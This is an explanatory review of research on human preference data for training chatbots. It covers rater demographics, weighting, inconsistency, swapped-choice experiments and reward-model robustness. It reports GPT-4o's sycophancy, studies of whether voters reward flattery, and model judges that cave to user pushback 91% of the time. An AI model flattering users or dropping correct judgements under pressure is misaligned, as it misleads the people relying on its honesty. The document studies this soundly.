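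In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. By August, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of lasting usefulness. It still tracked whether users came back, reasoning that people return to useful things. But users also returned to the flattering GPT-4o, so return visits are not enough on their own to measure usefulness.

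Some users kept wanting the agreeable model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, devoted users protested that its replacement was cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Their preference was real and had long outlasted the momentary pleasure of being praised, but the volume of their protest was a poor guide to how many others shared it.

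### What different groups of voters reward

Outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but they can study several public collections of human choices between AI answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each difference in words. Then they estimated how much each difference affected an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. They left out questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, so that the results would mostly reflect taste.

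On Arena, refusing a request had the strongest effect, cutting an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type added 19. The researchers found that many of the refusals were proper responses to toxic requests, where the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users favoured slang and jokes, while Anthropic's crowdworkers and the annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested subjects, disliked them. Reddit users also liked critical answers that dwelt on harms and drawbacks, so volunteers don't necessarily reward agreeableness.

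The same person might vote differently on Arena than as an Anthropic crowdworker, so differences between the two groups' votes don't by themselves show that Arena attracts people with looser morals. An Arena voter has usually written the request herself and gets nothing from a refusal, while a crowdworker is doing paid work for a company that has told her it cares about harm.

Answers with a particular feature can also lose more often even when voters don't dislike that feature. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these choices could still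 learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when it is relevant.

Developers can edit such data. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 Arena examples in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser. A reward model trained on the edited votes got 46.2% of a set of safety questions right, compared with 8.9% before and 25% for guessing, and it did about as well as before on everything else. This edit takes little work, and developers have good reason to make it. But it records the opposite of what the voters chose, so on these questions the model learns the developer's preferences.

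### Do voters reward flattery?

The GPT-4o episode suggests that people simply like models to agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three collections of human choices. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or caution. A model judge rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. On 299 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the judge matched their majority view 92% of the time.

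| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap is the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the share won by the less agreeable one. The overall gap is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The last column, which covers invalid claims about morality or personal conduct, such as a user's claim that she was entitled to read her sister's diary, is more worrying. There, Arena voters strongly favoured the answer that took the user's side, Anthropic's crowdworkers slightly favoured it, and the Community Alignment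 annotators slightly favoured the one that didn't. On Arena the gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for minor matters to 16.3 for serious ones, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the tasks. Arena users vote on their own conversations, Anthropic's workers chose as if they had written the request, and the Community Alignment project was designed to study differences in values. The prompts also differed, so the study can't show how much of the variation comes from the voters themselves and how much from their circumstances. But it counts against the idea that human feedback trains models to flatter, regardless of who gives it.

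The study doesn't rule out thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it didn't include OpenAI's data. A slight preference in the votes can also grow in training, as happened with the goodbyes on Meta AI. Removing users' votes wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, however. The same researchers found that telling a model judge to value qualities such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with telling it to play them down. Placing a user's profile directly before her question raised such agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

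### The case for asking users anyway

Cai and Li argue that as people bring more varied questions to chatbots, they increasingly ask about things annotators know little about. A beekeeper who asks about a failing hive can tell whether the reply fits her hive. Like hundreds of millions of other users, she is also doing a real task, at no cost to the developer.

Users catch faults too. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false statements by the model, together with other labelled comparisons, to make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor. Users' reactions also helped expose GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days, after OpenAI's own evaluations had missed it.

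The usual reply is that users vote carelessly. When crowdworkers reviewed ratings from BlenderBot 3's users, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, though a crowdworker who disagrees with a user about the user's own conversation isn't necessarily right. Cai and Li propose a way to find careless voters without checking individual answers. The company shows users pairs of answers from two different models, one of which it knows to be better on average. A user who reads carefully should choose the better model's answer more often than one who clicks at random. They write this as

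P(user picks the better model) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where p is how often a fully attentive person would pick the better model, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the better model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62% and a coin-tosser 50%. Over 50 votes that comes to about 37, 31 and 25 choices. An algorithm estimates η from each user's record, and the company drops the users with the lowest scores.

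Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, using a reward model's choices to represent careful judgement and random choices to represent carelessness. They dropped the bottom fifth of users and trained a model on the remaining votes. In one setting, its win rate against the original model was 64%, compared with 58% when they used everyone's votes. In another, the gain was one percentage point. The method failed when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

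Suppose a real user reads every answer closely but prefers the weaker model's short replies, so she picks them 60% of the time. Because η can't fall below zero, the algorithm will treat her votes as random and may discard them. This couldn't happen in the simulation, where all the attentive users shared one taste. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that the better model's average advantage is the same for every user, and they suggest grouping users when their prompts differ. Grouping users by taste might also protect her votes, but the company would first have to recognise that her choices reflect a taste.

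Filtering also doesn't account for people who never vote. Nam and colleagues' analysis of what developers typed next partly addresses this. It detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating, and its labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases checked. However, more than 90% of turns still gave no sign of whether the developer was satisfied.

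## Do different groups of people prefer different answers?

An unrepresentative pool of raters distorts feedback data only if the missing people would have chosen different answers. For example, if people over 55 liked the same answers as people under 35, hiring only young raters would not distort the data.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether different groups prefer different answers. In late 2023, the team recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The UK and US groups roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but the full sample leans White, Western and educated. The team asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two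 about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, in about 50 words each, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

### Differences between groups

The models ranked differently depending on where participants came from. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so the winner could easily change from one draw to the next. Groups also talked about different topics. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel, so a model could rank lower among them just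 because it gave poor travel advice. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation.

The researchers also simulated one group choosing a model for everybody. They drew 100 people from the US sample, took the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how much the rest of the sample liked it. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that the population liked less than those picked by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 White participants picked models that the population as a whole liked more than the representative groups' picks, but non-White participants were worse off with those models, which the overall average would not show.

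In a much larger study, preferences differed most by age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE from the judgements of 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then chose the better one or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28. The average difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

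A shift of three places may be smaller than it sounds, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score can move one of them several places. Age also made the most difference among only three traits, since the researchers didn't sample by gender, education or income. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that it matters whom a company asks.

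Other traits matter more on other subjects. For Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender, written by a model without safety filtering. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. Age made a difference only to ratings of helpfulness. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they aren't gaps in points on the five-point scale.)

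### Differences within groups

Members of the same group often disagreed too. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Women saw more toxicity than men on average, but alpha was 0.38 within both groups. Across the groups, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

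The best evidence on differences between countries comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India before the Community Alignment dataset was collected. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom." For most requests, three of the answers differed along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

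The five countries looked much alike. In each, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share lay towards each extreme. Knowing that someone was French, for example, gave little idea of whether she would want religious comfort or secular advice. This similarity is surprising because the two scales explain a lot of the difference between countries in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked alike because the requests were everyday and not political.

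Countries also differed in how often people picked the fourth option, a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers left it out of the main analysis because it usually leaned secular or self-expressive and would have biased the choice. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The wide spread of values therefore reflects only the cases in which people chose one of the other three answers.

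With this much variation within a country, no single model is likely to be most people's favourite. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when shown with three others picked at random.

### Where groups agree

People disagree least about whether a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. Most PRISM participants said these qualities were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. When asked how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, they gave an average score of 54, and their answers covered most of the scale.

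People with opposite political views can like the same answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 divisive issues each, such as whether abortion should be legal. Participants rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph. The two sides' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Approval of balanced answers was also less than 10% lower than approval of answers that argued the participant's own side. On every issue, at least one answer got high approval from both sides.

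A pool with too many liberals might therefore distort the feedback less than expected, at least if raters score answers one at a time. The imbalance matters more in pairwise comparisons, because a conservative who likes the balanced answer almost as much as the conservative one may still pick the conservative one every time.

### When the answers on offer are nearly alike

Raters' choices can reveal a difference in preference only if the answers they compare differ on that point. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One rater would like a reply that draws on her faith, and another would like a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, both raters will choose on other grounds, perhaps length or warmth, and the data won't show their disagreement. Recruiting more religious raters won't reveal it either, because they will see the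 same secular answers.

Sets of answers from one model often leave out some values. The researchers had 21 models answer the everyday requests from their survey, then looked at sets of four answers from the same model, because raters usually see at most four. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of the people surveyed.

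The researchers then tested how this affects training. They took the prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with a model judge that always picked the more traditional answer. Such a consistent preference should be easy to train into a model. They trained two Llama models on the judge's choices using DPO and measured how often each trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's. A rate of 50% means training had no effect.

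| Source of the candidate answers | Smaller Llama | Larger Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 49% | 50% |
| PRISM's original 21 models | 56% | 53% |
| One model asked for four answers with "diverse values" | 81% | 82% |

Using 21 models instead of one added little variety, because the models had similar default answers. They could write traditional answers but seldom did unless asked. Adding a one-line request for variety to the prompt helped far more. The researchers used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 raters made about 233,000 comparisons.

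Telling a model to display different values probably makes it more likely to bring in irrelevant ones, which may explain the irrelevant answers about sustainability that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment. But without some effort to vary the values in the answers, a developer could survey a perfectly representative sample of humanity and conclude that everyone wants much the same thing.

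### What weighting can and can't repair

To get a representative pool, researchers can use stratified sampling, dividing the population into groups and recruiting a set number of people from each. Petrova and colleagues did this for 22 overlapping groups, defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and collected at least 1,848 comparisons from each. This provides enough data to study small groups, which the researchers scale back to their census share when calculating the overall result.

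It is hard to recruit raters who match a target population. Zhang and colleagues asked a data-labelling company for raters who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, education and ethnicity. Of the raters recruited, 69% in India were men, only 8% in France were known to be 55 or over, and 77% in the US had completed at least a first stage of higher education. Older raters struggled with the software, and the company had to help them by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

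The alternative is to keep everyone and count them differently. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out the general rule: multiply each group's result by that group's share of the population and add up the products. Imagine a pool that is much younger than the population, with raters choosing between answers A and B:

| Age | Share of raters | Share of population | Share preferring A |
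|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 40 and over | 30% | 70% | 35% |

The raw result is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 35% = 59.5% for A. Using the population shares instead gives 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 35% = 45.5%, so B wins. Each younger rater now counts as about 0.43 of a person and each older rater as 2.33. This makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. A pool of 1,000 raters weighted this way is about as informative as 570 raters who already match the population.

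The calculation is correct only if the older raters are typical of older people. People over 40 who sign up for online rating work are presumably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and may prefer different answers. If 55% of all people over 40 would prefer A, rather than the 35% found among the raters, the true figure for the population is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 55% = 59.5%. In that case, the raw result was right by accident and weighting made it less accurate. Researchers could not detect this error from the ratings alone. Weighting by more traits, such as education or how often someone uses AI, helps only if those traits account for the difference between raters and everyone else.

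Adding traits also makes the groups smaller. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 has an average of 28 people in each. A percentage based on 28 people has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and some combinations would contain two people or none. Petrova and colleagues address this by giving each model a basic score plus separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then averaging the adjustments by census share. Every young participant then contributes to the estimate for youth, but the method assumes that being young changes preferences in the same way for Democrats and Republicans.

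### How much does a demographic label tell us?

Some researchers doubt that group differences matter much, because demographic labels poorly predict what a particular person prefers. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports no relevant link between people's backgrounds and how they judge texts. It also notes that some studies found demographics improved predictions but didn't check whether tracking each rater's own record would have worked as well.

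Two follow-ups to PRISM support the same conclusion. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict choices held back from the analysis. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared tastes improved it by 1.11. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model tuned to their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials, one tuned to everybody's ratings in 28.5%, the untuned model in 22.0%, and a model given a description of the participant, such as age, gender and job, in 17.7%. The descriptions also made the model's answers shorter, and shorter answers usually lost, which weakens the last result as evidence against using demographic labels.

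Demographic labels predict ratings better in some other studies. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that race was among the most useful predictors of how individuals would rate toxic comments. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links ethnicity to polarised ratings in all but one of the datasets it covers, while the effect of age varied by dataset. These studies mostly concern offensive language, where a rater may belong to the group under attack, so they don't contradict weak results for ordinary conversations.

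The objection is a good reason not to guess a person's tastes from her age or treat one Brazilian as representative of Brazil, but the make-up of the pool can still matter. If 60% of younger people and 80% of older people prefer answer A, the best guess for anyone is A, whatever their age. Yet an all-young pool would understate older people's support for A by 20 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model would learn a gap between the answers' scores of about 0.4 from the younger group and 1.4 from the older one.

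The PRISM results suggest that, in short and fairly ordinary conversations, most of the preferences a reward model can learn are shared by everyone. But they probably understate how much people differ. Chen and colleagues found that participants differed consistently in how much they cared about features such as length, but a typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to establish one person's tastes. Raters are also inconsistent, which limits any prediction of their choices. And PRISM's answers came from the same 21 models whose default answers were so similar that Zhang and colleagues' perfectly consistent judge had little to choose between.

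Wu and Bodhwani think labels are most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it. In their example, one group chooses answer A 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model's overall prediction of 50% is still correct, so a developer who had discarded the labels because they predict individuals poorly could not detect the error.

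## Do raters' answers measure preferences at all?

Raters asked for a score will give one whether or not they have a preference. In PRISM, where participants scored answers on a slider, one person said "Hello" to a model on three occasions. Each time the model replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The person scored that reply 10, 50 and 100. A developer who had only one of those scores might mistake it for a firm preference.

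Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that AI researchers have put great effort into combining people's ratings and very little into checking whether the ratings measure preferences. If many don't, better methods of combining them won't help.

### Opinions that people make up as they answer

The worry that people's answers don't measure their preferences is much older than chatbots. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions at roughly two-year intervals. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

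People's answers from four years earlier predicted their latest answers just as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and nearly everyone else answered at random. On that account, the 13 in 20 people who matched their earlier answer were the roughly 30% who had an opinion, plus half of the 70% who were guessing and matched by luck. Researchers now call such guesses non-attitudes.

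Psychologists found a different problem. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between a bet with an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79, each with some risk of a loss. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic's conclusion is that people often have no ready-made ranking to report and build one as they answer. (Law and circumstance can also shape what people want, but here the question itself does the shaping.)

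If the same thing happens with AI answers, a rater could choose answer A over answer B and still give B the higher score. PRISM collected scores and Arena collects choices, so the same people might favour different models on each. Economists eventually eliminated these reversals in experimental markets that gave people repeated tries, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a rater who never sees her earlier answers gets no such correction.

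### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. In each of these examples from PRISM, one person gave different scores to the same answer.

| Kind of response | Example | What it tells a developer | What the researchers would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference and answers because she has to | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Nothing about her values | Drop it or give it less weight |
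| Constructed preference: she forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Something, but it may not hold in another context | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the score comes from a slip or a faulty task | A model's word-for-word repetition of the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | Nothing | Fix the task or screen raters |
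| Genuine preference: she has a real attitude, even if it isn't fully settled | A model's agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person, scored 63 and 85 | The most | Train on it, and keep the disagreement between raters |

Someone could reasonably find the Kanye reply balanced one day and evasive the next. The insurrection example is unusual, because genuine preferences usually stay the same over time and when the wording changes. It is in the table because the researchers sorted only cases where the scores conflicted.

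Asking raters the same question twice won't show whether they all understand it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If a user writes that she has lost her job, the first rater might always pick the answer that explains unemployment benefits, and the second the one that consoles her. Both are consistent, and they might even agree about which answer is more consoling, but they disagree about what "helpful" means. Coyne's complaint about "harmless" was similar, and the remedy is to rewrite the question. A developer that mistook this for a clash of values might instead build a separate model for each rater. To find such differences, researchers have to interview raters or test statistically whether groups use the criterion differently.

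### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by finding pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counting a gap of at least 15 points out of 100 as a conflict. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

Both rates probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM conflicts involved the same prompt and the same answer, so in the others the person was scoring different text. In four of the seven PluriHarms request pairs, the researchers considered one request worse than the other. People rated the worse request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, as they should have.

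The other three PluriHarms pairs are better evidence because each contained two versions of essentially the same request. In 17% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, then gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 24% of comparisons for the reactor requests, but in only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

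The researchers also classified the 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, judging 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine preference. These proportions don't apply to feedback data in general, because the exercise left out everyone who answered consistently. The classification also relied heavily on the researchers' view of whether anybody could care about the content, and they classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. Some of these conflicts may have arisen because PRISM participants scored several opening answers side by side, so a plain "Hi there!" could have lost points next to a friendlier greeting.

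### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each rater an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within one theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

Variance measures how spread out scores are. The ratio is the variance of a rater's scores on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the average variance of random sets of her scores. If her scores for privacy requests have a variance of 400 and random sets of her scores have an average variance of 800, her ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that her scores for privacy requests are no more alike than her scores for unrelated requests.

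The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. In their abstract, the researchers describe this gap as the shift in mean ratings from removing inconsistent raters. But removing them would raise the mean by only about 6.6 points, because they are half of the raters.

The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure matches the sum of these counts if the dataset has about 150 requests. In that case, removing the inconsistent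 raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts. That would still matter to a developer deciding which requests its model should refuse, although some verdicts on borderline requests would change with any change of panel.

More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure whether a person would give the same rating again. One rater might condemn every request about drugs, while another gives a low score to a question about how painkillers work and a high score to a request for a methamphetamine recipe. The second rater has read more carefully, but she can look less consistent because her ratings within the theme vary more. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 13-point gap as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive, but it may partly reflect whether people judge requests by their topic or their details.

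### Fifty people and 200 swapped choices

Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if someone changed their choices. He borrowed the method from choice-blindness experiments, in which psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly handed them the one they hadn't chosen. Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, he showed them the selected answer on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, he showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

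Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Once answers to a follow-up questionnaire are counted, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who hadn't objected to any. Paid participants have little reason to object. Many of the pairs may also have been close calls. The answers came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and participants agreed with its original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If someone barely preferred one answer, it isn't so surprising that she could defend the other. Wu's result suggests that people hold many of these preferences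 loosely, and that a written justification is poor evidence of a real preference. It doesn't mean that 91% of choices were wrong, because Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen.

### How much bad data a reward model can absorb

Wu then trained reward models on the same Anthropic dataset after reversing some of the labels, so that the losing answer counted as the winner. He tested them on comparisons with unaltered labels and measured the average gap between their scores for the winner and the loser. The gap halved when he had reversed about 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), and about 33% for a model with 2 billion.

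Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the winner higher, hardly changed. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, and it was still above 61% when he reversed 30%. The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the formula gives a score gap of about 1.39. Reversing 30% of the labels at random cuts A's share to 62% and the gap to 0.49, but A still scores higher, so the model still counts as accurate on this pair.

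A developer could therefore check accuracy and miss the damage. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and graded the selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the selections improved on random choice, and at 50% they were no better. Yet the scores the damaged models gave their selections kept rising as the number of answers grew. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it mostly intact. People presumably also waver most on comparisons with narrow gaps.

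The larger of these two models tolerated twice as much corruption as the smaller, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and commercial reward models can be far larger than either. Nobody has measured what share of real labels is effectively random, so we don't know whether developers are near these thresholds.

Model judges have a different weakness from human raters. Wu told 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always corrected him. But when he correctly described a judge's choice and then said the other answer was much better, the typical judge gave in 91% of the time.

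### Beliefs about the system and the rater's own state

A rater's choice may also depend on what she has already seen the system do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to help train a self-driving car by choosing between simulated driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving.

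The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed quality checks, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, this is an experimental finding, and the participants' behaviour makes sense, because a fast route past a cliff is a good choice only for a car that can stay on the road. Similarly, a rater who thinks a chatbot is unreliable might prefer that it send people to a doctor, while one who trusts it might want a direct answer. Nobody has shown this for chatbots, but if it happens, ratings of the same answer could change as the technology's reputation improves.

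The idea that stress changes a rater's ratings is so far only a proposal. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who work under strain, or who read distressing material all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw their evidence of strain mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from websites, and say that direct evidence from preference raters is limited.

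Strain could bias raters toward comforting answers. As an example with invented numbers, if strain affects a fifth of ratings and makes the rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47, a score gap of about 0.12 in log-odds. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the gap, because the errors all favor the comforting answer. To test whether this happens, researchers would need records of what each rater had read and for how long, which only the companies have.

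### Why imperfect ratings can still be useful

Many comparisons are easy, such as choosing between a right and a wrong answer to a sum. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where the difference in quality is clear. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time, which they couldn't have done if they were mostly guessing. Doubts about whether raters' answers measure preferences apply more to questions of political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

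Random guessing also does limited damage. Suppose 40% of raters have a real preference, three-quarters of them for answer A, and the other 60% choose at random. A still gets 60% of the votes. The reward model learns that A is preferred, though less strongly than it is among raters with a real preference. Raters without a preference do more damage when they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, because their votes don't cancel out.

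Raters who waver may be doing more than guessing. A rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts shows a tendency, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers can reasonably train on such a tendency if the rater is weighing real considerations, such as kindness against frankness, a little differently each time. They object when the 75% comes from something irrelevant, such as which answer appeared first or whether the prompt contained an alarming technical term. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the percentage alone, but they can by changing the order or wording and asking again.

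Such checks needn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Letting raters answer "I don't know" could also help, since adding that option to opinion surveys changes the results a lot.

Deciding what to do with the raters who fail is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, race, education, income and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent in PluriHarms, so filtering out inconsistent raters probably wouldn't remove one demographic group much more than another. With only 97 people in that analysis, they couldn't rule out small differences. But the inconsistent raters were more permissive, so the filter would still remove a point of view, as OpenAI's agreement test could. A model trained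 on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests.

On political questions, a filter might also favour people who follow politics. Converse found that opinions were much steadier among people who had shown a particular interest in an issue, and he linked instability to a lack of information or interest. Answers were least stable on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on it. A filter that kept only real opinions would have excluded everyone else, although housing policy affected them too.

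## How does training combine conflicting preferences?

Raters would disagree with one another even if they all had firm preferences and reported them accurately. A reward model gives each answer only one score, so training has to settle these disagreements. Developers seldom choose a voting rule to do this, but when they fit Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's comparisons at once, they are in effect using a rule close to the Borda count.

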